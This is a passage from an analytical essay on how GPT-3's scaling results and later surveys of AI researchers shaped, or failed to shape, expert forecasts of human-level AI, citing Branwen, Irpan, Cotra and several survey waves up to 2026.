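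Another chart shows the same effect on a single made-up task, in which the model has to remove stray symbols from a word, such as turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". With one example, the 1.3-billion-parameter model got 1 percent right, the 13-billion-parameter model 7 percent and GPT-3 45 percent. With 100 examples, the three models got 4, 27 and 67 percent.

These charts linked GPT-3's abilities to the scaling trend. Testing eight models of different sizes in the same way produced a series of results that someone could extend to larger models, which a single translation by GPT-3 could not provide. The vertical axis also measures how well a model picks up a task from a handful of examples, which is closer to what people want from AI than low loss is.

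Larger models generally gained more from examples in the prompt, but there were exceptions, and Brown and colleagues warned against treating the 42-test average as a rigorous measure. On SuperGLUE, examples added about 10 points for the smallest model and 15 for GPT-3. On LAMBADA, they lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raised GPT-3's by about 10. But on TriviaQA, the gain grew to 16 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and then fell to 7 for GPT-3, which already did well without examples.

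It was also unclear what the models were learning from the examples. For translation, GPT-3 must have learned French during training, so the examples could only show it which task to do. For removing symbols, it looks more like GPT-3 learned something new from the examples, because it got only 8 percent right without them and the task is unlikely to appear often in web text. Brown and colleagues left the question open and thought the answer probably varied by task.

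### Which abilities rose smoothly and which jumped

The average hides large differences between tasks. These are few-shot scores, in percent, for all eight models:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | SuperGLUE | Removing symbols | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0 | 50.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 350 million | 16.3 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| 760 million | 26.5 | 56.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
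| 1.3 billion | 32.1 | 60.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3 | 64.3 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6 | 63.6 | 11.0 | 11.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 57.5 | 66.9 | 27.3 | 55.5 | 8.4 |
| 175 billion | 71.2 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 100.0 | 80.4 |

TriviaQA scores rise at every step, and SuperGLUE scores rise with one small dip. Someone who had seen only the first seven rows could have made a decent guess at the last one. Two-digit addition, by contrast, rises slowly to 12 percent, then jumps to 56 percent when the model doubles in size. Three-digit addition stays below 1 percent for six models in a row, and nothing in those six scores suggests that GPT-3 would get 80 percent.

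The table exaggerates the final jump somewhat, because GPT-3 is 13 times larger than the model above it, while each of the other models is only two or three times larger than the one before. The scoring may also make steady progress look like a jump, because a sum with one wrong digit counts as completely wrong. The same thing happened with Henighan and colleagues' question about the second president. Researchers later argued over how many such jumps were real.

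### What the scaling laws had predicted

The scaling laws gave a numerical prediction only for the loss, and it was close. Brown and colleagues also expected few-shot learning to improve. They reasoned that loss falls smoothly with scale and tracks performance on many tasks, so it was "plausible" that the ability to learn from a prompt would grow in a similar way. They were right about the direction for most of the tests, but they did not predict how large the gains would be or where they would appear. Nobody could have worked out from the equations that accuracy on two-digit addition would rise sharply at around 13 billion parameters, or that the 175-billion-parameter model would still perform at chance when comparing the meaning of a word in two sentences.

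Branwen wrote that GPT-3's loss had continued "as forecasted" but that its few-shot learning had not been predicted. He added that the standard test scores wouldn't have led anyone to expect its jokes and poems. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more data.

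GPT-3 gave forecasters new data to extrapolate from, with scores on dozens of tasks across eight model sizes. Branwen used the charts to estimate that models would master WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by about 10 trillion parameters. Such an estimate is reasonable when scores have been improving steadily, but there is no trend to extend when they are still near zero, as they were for three-digit addition until the 13-billion-parameter model.

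Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up training on prediction alone would probably "hit limits", partly because it treats every token as equally important and gives a model no experience of the physical world. They suggested learning the model's goals from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and adding images. Their view is close to the weak version of the scaling hypothesis.

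## Who changed their minds before ChatGPT?

OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper online on 28 May 2020, without a blog post or a publicity campaign. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen complained that it had received almost no attention. GPT-3 became famous about seven weeks later, in July, when outsiders with early access began to show what they had made with it, so anyone who changed their mind in June was mostly reacting to the paper and its charts.

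### A quiet paper and a noisy summer

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* immediately after the release. The blogger liked language models and ran a chatbot built on GPT-2, but saw GPT-3 as "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had already shown what happens when a Transformer gets much bigger, and other labs had since built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. The few-shot results didn't impress nostalgebraist either, because on SuperGLUE the first example in the prompt helped but further examples added little. For practical work, nostalgebraist expected a few days of preparing labelled data to give better results than any prompt.

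The most popular reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a well-known AI forecaster. Kokotajlo pointed out that the GPT-2 paper had predicted more impressive and more general abilities from scaling up the same design, and that GPT-3 had confirmed the prediction. The comment gives no dates or probabilities, so we can't tell how far Kokotajlo's timelines moved.

In the comments, nostalgebraist accepted that GPT-3 had confirmed a familiar prediction, but disagreed with other readers about what would come next. In the GPT-3 paper's charts for individual tasks, few-shot accuracy had almost levelled off by 175 billion parameters on many tasks, including at least five of the six reading-comprehension tests. Results on other tasks were too noisy to show a trend, while scores on many of the translation tests and a few others were still improving. So nostalgebraist was extrapolating too,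 but from accuracy on particular tasks, which gave much less reason for excitement than the smooth line for loss.

The mood changed once people could try the model. OpenAI gave selected users access through an API, which let their programs send prompts to GPT-3 on the company's computers. On 13 July, the developer Sharif Shameem showed a tool that turned a plain-English description of a web page's layout into code. A week later, Tech Brew (2020) listed more demonstrations, including a search engine, a plug-in for design software and an essay by GPT-3 about itself. By August, the growing list in Synced (2020) included tools that created recipes and wrote comedy sketches. Rao's *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype* describes GPT-3 going viral over a single weekend while many researchers, Rao included, tried to lower expectations.

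On 19 July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." MIT Technology Review printed more of the remark in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*. Altman called GPT-3 impressive but said it had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. He also wrote that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse". Someone who cared more about the trend than about this model could easily hold both views.

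GPT-3 was hard to judge from the demonstrations because people posted their best results. In a rare estimate of its success rate, quoted in Willison (2020), the data scientist Max Woolf found 30 to 40 percent of GPT-3's joke tweets usable, compared with 5 to 10 percent for GPT-2. Access was also uneven. According to Synced, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and one of the best-known critics of language models, had repeatedly asked for access without success.

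The demonstrations did not persuade the critics. In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". A sceptic on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The case against the import of GPT-3* (2020), called it a towering achievement but a dead end towards human-level AI. The sceptic's main evidence was that GPT-3's design came from a 2017 paper, with three numbers made much bigger. The sceptic reasoned that if researchers had found nothing better in three years, GPT-3 was probably the end of a line of work.

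Branwen drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that if an obsolete design, trained in the simplest possible way, could do this much, a better design would do more. Both arguments are reasonable, and GPT-3's scores alone weren't enough to show which was right.

In a later review of the May post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but withdrew some of it. nostalgebraist conceded that it had been valuable to learn what happens at such a large scale, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel", and acknowledged having treated it as settled that large Transformers behave like small ones, when people still disputed this. The API had also come as a complete surprise, because nostalgebraist had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting for real work.

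By the end of 2020 the GPT-3 paper had won a best-paper award. Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that researchers were by then scrambling to explain how they had predicted it all along. This is one person's irritated impression, but it is a good reason to prefer what people wrote in 2020 to what they remembered later.

### The people who made the bet

Some people at OpenAI had to form a view before there was any result. Tom Brown, the GPT-3 paper's first author, described their reasoning in an August 2020 talk, *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown* (Brown, 2020). He said GPT-2 mattered because its scores rose with size, which amounted to a rough prediction without much evidence behind it. Kaplan and colleagues then made far more detailed predictions. Brown, who played only a small part in their work, compared their charts to a production function, which economists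 use to relate a factory's output to its inputs.

OpenAI built GPT-3 to test three predictions: that loss would keep following the scaling trend, that larger models would learn more from their prompts, and that lower loss would bring better scores on many tasks. There was some early evidence for the second prediction, because loss fell over the course of a passage and fell further in larger models. Brown said that the predictions had held up well enough for OpenAI to invest in another hundredfold increase in scale.

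Before the run, Brown thought there was "maybe a 60% chance" that the loss would keep following the curve. The physicists on the team were more optimistic because they "had more trust in the law of straight lines". Brown gave the 60% figure after the result was known, so even this is a recollection, but it was only a few months old and the figure is modest enough to be believable.

For Brown, the trend came first and GPT-3 was a test of it. By Bayes' rule, an event that someone thought 60 percent likely can multiply their probability for any hypothesis by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Suppose, for illustration, that Brown had put 30 percent on the idea that scale is the main driver of progress. The result could then have raised that to at most 50 percent. Someone who had thought the event unlikely could have moved much further. The physicists therefore had little to learn from GPT-3's loss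 compared with outsiders who had expected the curve to bend.

Brown gave no date for human-level AI. Brown's short answer about the next five to ten years was "I don't know", though Brown did expect AI to reach into every part of life in that time. Brown advised researchers to set aside two hours every couple of years to write down their predictions and what would change their minds.

Jared Kaplan, one of those physicists, later gave a similar account in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (Kaplan, 2025). He recalled that finding trends as precise as those in physics had given the team a lot of conviction that AI would keep improving. The trends were precise, but it is harder to check how strong the conviction was in early 2020. Brown's 60 percent suggests that it varied within the team.

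It is less clear when two of OpenAI's leaders, Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, became convinced that scaling would work. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, both have said that the discovery of scaling laws led them to build much larger models. But Branwen wrote in 2020 that the two already believed in the scaling hypothesis in a way that Google's researchers did not. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also quotes Sutskever as saying that the ideas for deep learning had all existed, and that people lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work. Amodei also co-wrote the January 2020 paper. The measurements probably turned a strong hunch into a case for spending millions of dollars, rather than changing either man's mind.

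### Gwern Branwen

Branwen was at first sceptical that enough computing power would bring intelligence. In 2004, when Branwen first took an interest in AI, the argument looked like numerology because nobody had a general method that could use the power. By 2020 Branwen thought the argument had become more plausible every year since 2010, but still expected scaling to run into trouble soon. Results from several large models by Google, Microsoft and others suggested that the scaling curves had started to bend, and that by about 100 billion parameters further scaling might be hard to justify.

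GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and Branwen saw no noticeable change in the trend. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen admitted being wrong and concluded that models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful, at a cost of perhaps $10 million to $100 million each. The essay gives no probability or date for human-level AI, so the change can't be quantified. Branwen has also edited it since 2020. The main reasons it gives for the change are that the scaling curve had not bent and that GPT-3 could learn from examples. It also emphasizes GPT-3's poems and jokes, so the demonstrations played some part too.

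Branwen's account had become more dramatic by August 2024, when he called GPT-3 the "crucial test" in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*. He said the results should have been far better than GPT-2's if scaling worked and unimpressive if it didn't. He remembered opening the paper, seeing the few-shot learning chart within a page or two and being convinced. This may well be the chart that nostalgebraist missed on a first reading and later found more impressive than the rest.

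The same interview gives a more gradual account. Between about 2005 and 2010, Branwen expected human-level AI well after 2050. After neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, Branwen's expected date moved about two years closer every year. Branwen described small pieces of evidence accumulating like drops of water as datasets and models grew, and said there was "no real eureka moment". This is hard to reconcile with the story about the chart, unless GPT-3 settled a question that Branwen had nearly answered already. The 2020 essay fits that reading, since Branwen took the hypothesis seriously but expected it to fail soon.

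Branwen also thought that people had put too much weight on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Expectations for reinforcement learning rose sharply after that, but the large projects that followed worked in simulated games and not on hard problems outside them. Branwen began to suspect that the expectations were too high, and became sure of it when the GPT models succeeded.

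*The Scaling Hypothesis* also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who joked that extrapolating GPT-3's performance suggests that the answer to "life, the universe and everything" is 4.398 trillion parameters. The number is 2 to the power 42, and 42 is the answer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The joke shows that Hinton had noticed the trend, but not whether he believed it would continue, so it isn't enough to count him as an early convert.

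### Alex Irpan

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who works on robotics, left the clearest record of a change of mind. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, and compares a new forecast with one from 2015. Irpan updated the forecast again in January 2024.

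| Forecast made in | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2045 | 2070 |

Irpan's median moved by only five years in 2020, but the probability of AGI by 2045 rose from 10 to 50 percent. Part of that rise came from correcting the 2015 forecast, which had put 40 percent of the probability in the five years before 2050 and which Irpan now called "absurdly skewed". Irpan also widened the forecast after being surprised more often than expected, in both directions. Neither the correction nor the widening is a reason to think AI is closer. Irpan said the exact years came from a gut feeling.

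Other reasons did point to faster progress. Irpan had underestimated improvements in research tools, such as better software libraries. These improvements multiply, so ten tools, each 1.26 times better, make research about ten times more productive. Irpan attributed this change of mind partly to an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, so it had little to do with scaling.

Data was a bigger concern. In 2015, most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. Engineers can easily specify a model ten times larger, but if it needs ten times as many labels, people have to write them. Irpan compared the Baidu team's scaling laws with those of Kaplan and colleagues and estimated that a tenfold larger model needs between 4 and 50 times as much data. If people had to label it all, progress would eventually stall. GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text, and new methods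 were doing something similar with images, which made this obstacle look much smaller. This argument depends on how GPT-3 learned, regardless of how well it wrote.

Irpan also came to expect more of the progress towards AGI to come from compute. In 2015 the guess was half from compute and half from better algorithms. By 2020 it was 65 percent and 35 percent, because so many successes had come from scaling up existing models. A larger role for compute shortens timelines because new ideas depend on a fairly small research community, while customers all over the world pay for better hardware. Irpan knew that the scaling laws would start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, less than ten times GPT-3's size, but thought models would probably keep improving past that point at a different rate.

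The demonstrations mattered less, because Irpan had already changed the forecast before people started playing with GPT-3, but the model's results were better than expected and prompted the post. Irpan found the code-writing tools most interesting and thought a version five times better could become essential for routine programming. Even so, Irpan did not consider GPT-3 "by itself, a reason to radically adjust". Unsupervised learning might work much better for language than for anything else, in which case Irpan would be paying too much attention to its successes.

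The biggest change for Irpan was that by 2020, with many gaps and some luck, Irpan could imagine a route to AGI. In 2015 there had seemed to be none. In the imagined route, a company builds a useful product on a large model and uses the revenue to buy more hardware, which makes a larger model possible. Irpan thought this unlikely but worth taking seriously.

In 2024, Irpan wrote that the 2020 change was mostly because the scaling hypothesis had "real weight behind it". The original post lists compute last of five reasons, without ranking it above the others. The 2024 account omits the better tools and the correction of a badly shaped forecast, though it isn't wrong to stress scale, which also comes up in the original post's discussions of data and GPT-3. By 2024, Irpan had raised compute's share to 80 percent. The median stayed at 2045 even after ChatGPT, and only the chance of an early arrival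 went up.

### Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Cotra's draft report on "biological anchors" estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It did this by comparing the computation required with that of the human brain and other biological processes. Moravec had made a similar argument, and Irpan thought such arguments oversimplified the question.

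Cotra (2022) writes in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that most of the work on the report took place between May 2019 and July 2020. The work began after GPT-2 but about eight months before the first OpenAI scaling paper, and it ended just after GPT-3. The report gave transformative AI about a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a median date of around 2050. This was close to Cotra's own overall view, which had fluctuated a good deal.

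By August 2022, Cotra had moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to about 35 percent. Some of the reasons had little to do with new evidence. Cotra was now using a more specific and somewhat lower bar, an AI that could automate much of AI research, and thought that training it might take less compute than the report had assumed. Other reasons came from progress in the field, where deep learning had kept improving with scale without any major failure, and scores on some tests had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

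Only part of the ten-year change can therefore count as evidence that the trend persuades people. The continued success of scaling is trend evidence, and so, more loosely, are the test scores, because they came from repeated measurements rather than selected demonstrations. Viral demonstrations have no noticeable role in Cotra's list. But a person can also move a median by several years just by thinking harder about what they are forecasting. Cotra made the second estimate two years after the first and three months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT's popularity cannot explain the change.

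### What organisations did

The decision to train GPT-3 is the clearest case of an organisation acting on the trend. Branwen compared it to a start-up's bet that it knows an important secret, namely that the scaling hypothesis is true. OpenAI also had less money than Google and no comparable patron, so it needed each success to pay for the next increase in scale.

Open Philanthropy's forecasting work is a weaker example. It started before the scaling laws appeared, so they can't have prompted it, although they gave Cotra something new to consider. The foundation wanted the estimates for planning. Cotra's interview on the AXRP podcast, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), covered both how the model worked and how timelines should affect what people do.

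In July 2020, a group of volunteers founded EleutherAI to build a model like GPT-3 that anyone could download. They had released one with 20 billion parameters by February 2022. They clearly thought GPT-3's recipe would work for them, but their main aim was open access, which people can want without having short timelines.

Dario Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, some of the founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently more capable. In 2019 several of them made the idea precise by developing scaling laws, which partly justified training GPT-3. They expected rapid progress to continue, so they thought research on making powerful AI safe was urgent and had to involve the most capable models. This account came after ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic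 had an interest in showing that its founders had foreseen the progress, but the scaling papers and Brown's 2020 talk support much of it. Belief in the trend can't fully explain why the founders left OpenAI, because many who stayed also believed in it.

Larger companies took longer. In 2020, Branwen doubted that many organisations would change their approach to research because of GPT-3. DeepMind was looking for the right algorithms one at a time, and Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, seemed too focused on products to make such an expensive bet on scale. Several months after GPT-3, Branwen could not name a new model of the same general type that was even a tenth its size. By May 2022, however, Branwen reported that both labs were making scale a priority and that Facebook was about to release its own version of GPT-3. These companies may have come to believe in the scaling hypothesis or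 may only have wanted to keep up with a competitor. Either way, they were spending heavily on large language models months before ChatGPT appeared.

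## How much of the field was persuaded?

Irpan, Cotra and Branwen wrote about changing their minds, but researchers who read the GPT-3 paper and weren't persuaded rarely wrote about it, so finding out what they thought requires surveys. Several teams ran them, and the typical machine-learning researcher's predicted date for human-level AI hardly changed between 2016 and the summer of 2022.

### One year's movement in six years

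*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 with a very similar one from 2016. The respondents to all three were researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. They estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

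Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, add a reading from 2019, with a different definition.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| September to October 2019, some in March 2020 | 296 | 2060 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The 2019 survey is the closest we have to a measurement from just before the scaling papers. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of two large machine-learning conferences. About 20 percent replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Most answered about three months before Kaplan and colleagues published their paper, but because of a technical error, some answered a corrected version in March 2020, after that paper but before GPT-3. The definition was also easier to meet, since machines had to beat the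 median paid worker at only 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. An easier target should lead to earlier forecasts, so these respondents may have been slightly more cautious than the table suggests.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the original question again of the people who had answered it in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people the change isn't statistically significant, but it gives no sign that they had come to expect faster progress.

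The same researchers had noticed that language models were improving. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019 the date was 2034, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Transformer may be the reason. So a researcher could move a writing milestone 25 years earlier without changing the date for human-level AI. Other milestones are harder to interpret. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks in the 2016 survey with those in later surveys and found that 15 dates had moved later and only 3 earlier.

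The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, two years after GPT-3's release and almost four months before ChatGPT's. Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040 that month, while the average machine-learning author surveyed still forecast 2060.

The one-year change since 2016 is too small to mean anything. The 2016 date is 2061 with one method of combining the answers and 2058 with the method that Zhang and colleagues preferred. The 2022 result was first published as 2059 and became 2060 after data cleaning. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement.

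The steady median date doesn't prove that researchers ignored GPT-3. Someone who had already expected rapid progress could have seen it as more of the same. Six years without HLMI also rule out the earliest dates, which by itself pushes the median slightly later, so respondents could have come to expect slightly faster progress without the median changing. But answers to another question suggest that any such shift was small. In 2016, 67 percent of respondents said that their own area of AI had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, compared with 56 percent in 2022.

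The median also doesn't show how much researchers disagreed. The average forecast in 2022 gave a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2029, whereas Irpan, one of the clearest converts, had put 10 percent on AGI by 2035. The average gave more weight than Irpan did to both very early and very late dates, as we'd expect from combining a minority who thought HLMI was close with a majority who thought it was many decades away.

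*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median date of 2040 to 2050 from polls of experts in 2012 and 2013. The polls used a different question and different respondents, so the comparison does not show that the field had become more pessimistic by 2016. Still, the dates in surveys from 2016 to 2022 were not early compared with those in previous surveys.

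### What language researchers thought of scaling

Predicted dates are an indirect test, because someone can believe in scaling and still expect it to take a long time. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked about scaling itself in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* In May and June 2022, they surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle text and speech. The results cover the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years.

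Only 17 percent agreed that scaling up "established existing techniques", with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to practically solve any important real-world problem in NLP. This statement was close to the strong version of the scaling hypothesis, but limited to language.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. The average guess for this one was 47 percent, and the gap was the largest in the survey. Some of the other results, with the statements shortened, were:

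| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques can solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 25% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| The field should draw more on other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
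| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

The guesses are all much closer to 50 percent than the real answers, except on the one statement where the field was evenly split. This is partly due to the method. Respondents picked one of five ranges, each 20 points wide, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. People who have no idea tend to choose the middle range, which moves the average towards 50. So the 30-point gap on scaling probably exaggerates how wrong people were about their colleagues.

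The method doesn't explain all of the error, though, because respondents also misjudged which views were more popular. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half said the same of strong assumptions built in by experts. Respondents guessed that both views were less popular than the belief in scaling, but each was about three times as popular.

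There is reason to doubt anyone who recalls that the whole field converted after GPT-3. In mid-2022, a typical NLP researcher believed that nearly half the field thought scaling would be enough, but the true share was about one in six. Michael and colleagues suggest that the popular discussion of scaling may not have reflected what most of the community thought. Researchers could see where the money and attention were going, and may have mistaken this for agreement. In the same survey, 82 percent expected companies to produce the most-cited papers of the next decade, and 74 percent thought companies had too much influence on the field. People who complained about that influence also tended to complain about the focus on scale.

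The other 83 percent may still have learned something from GPT-3, because the statement is extreme and leaves no room for a single new technique this century. Someone who held only the weak version of the hypothesis ought to have rejected it. And 57 percent agreed that recent large-scale models, in language and in reinforcement learning, were "significant steps toward the development of AGI". Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told people to use whatever definition they thought best, so we can't say exactly what the 57 percent agreed to.

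Nobody asked respondents directly about the weak version. The closest question was where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, with 33 percent, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Respondents had expected "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular. So the weak version probably lacked a majority too, although "most influential" could mean several things.

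The 327 respondents were only about 5 percent of the people who qualified. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association, and 73 percent of respondents were academics. These two biases may partly offset each other. Americans were twice as likely as Europeans to think that a language model could understand language (61 percent against 31), and people who thought so tended to have more faith in scaling. Academics were more worried than people in industry about the influence of companies. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Only a very lopsided sample could turn a real majority for scaling into 17 percent, but the exact figure is unreliable. No earlier survey included the same question, so agreement could have been 5 percent in 2019, in which case GPT-3 would have persuaded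 quite a few people but nowhere near most of the field.

### The shift after ChatGPT

The median date for HLMI finally moved in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT appeared, falling from 2060 to 2047. The date for a 10 percent chance fell from 2029 to 2027. The survey now covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the four new venues answered much as the others did, so the larger sample doesn't explain the change.

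The shift is easier to trust than the date itself, because small changes in the question's wording move the date a long way. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. Nobody knows which is more accurate. The gap between them is larger than the 13-year shift, but the team used both forms of the question in both years, so the effect of wording should mostly cancel out in the comparison. Even the 34-year figure was nearer than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

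AI Impacts, the research group that runs the surveys, asked a separate set of participants when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds almost the same as doing every task, yet the median answer in 2023 was 2116, about 70 years later than for HLMI. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. One possible reason is that these participants first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The median date for full automation had been 2136 in the 2016 survey and 2164 in the 2022 survey, so researchers became more conservative between those surveys and less so in 2023.

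80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives another example of inconsistent forecasts, from 2023. Respondents put the chance of HLMI by the early 2030s at 25 percent, but their median estimate of the chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5 percent. A machine that can do every task can do AI research, so most respondents can't have considered the two estimates together.

None of these surveys isolates the cause of a shift. The timing of the 13-year shift fits ChatGPT's release, but GPT-4, Google's Bard, two widely signed open letters about AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation also came between the two surveys. GPT-4 was also a further step along the scaling trend, so even a perfect measurement of its effect wouldn't show whether people were reacting to the trend or to a product they had used. The published equations and GPT-3's scores had been available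 for two years by August 2022 without visibly changing the average researcher's view, so if trend evidence did persuade people in 2023, it didn't do so alone.

Earlier dates also did not mean that the field had accepted the scaling hypothesis. The preprint of the 2023 study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), includes a question about what had caused the past decade's progress. Respondents estimated how much progress would have been lost if only half as much of one input, such as funding, data or better algorithms, had been available. They thought that halving the fall in the price of computing would have cut progress most, but their estimates for the five inputs were fairly close. The team concluded that this counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver. However, surprisingly many people answered 0 or 100 percent,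 so some probably misunderstood the question.

Researchers also seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed. In 2023, only 10 percent thought their own date for HLMI differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's, but the answers ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away.

### Where opinion stands in 2026

More recent surveys give little sign that the field has accepted the strong version. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 AI researchers for a report in March 2025. Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That share is striking more than two years after ChatGPT, but it is hard to compare with the 17 percent from 2022, because this question was about AGI rather than language.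 Current approaches had also changed. By 2025 labs were putting much more effort into reinforcement learning, which a respondent could reasonably have counted as either scaling or a new idea. The question also didn't cover timing, so the 76 percent could include people who expected a breakthrough the next year.

In December 2024, over 1,000 authors from top AI conferences answered another survey. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In 2023 the forecast had been 27 years, or about 2050. The two figures may come from different methods, but they are no evidence that the 2023 shift continued. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems.

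The best current source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The Institute repeatedly surveys the same people, including AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts take some care over their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey. A separate group is made up of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

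The panel's survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

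The panel's median date of 2050 for a 50 percent chance of AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't. For a forecaster who gave the median answer to every question, the overall probability reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). That happens around 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. This is later than the 2047 that machine-learning authors gave for HLMI in 2023, even though HLMI includes physical work and the panel's AGI doesn't. The panel includes many people who don't build AI, and its members had to predict when a majority of them would agree that AGI had been achieved, which could easily be later than the achievement itself.

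The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it also shows how individuals' views change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, members predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved up by more than one level and 11 percent moved down by more than one.

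Averages like these hide wide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that one quarter of experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. The review also warns that AI optimists may be overrepresented in such samples, and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so we can't check whose probabilities deserve more weight.

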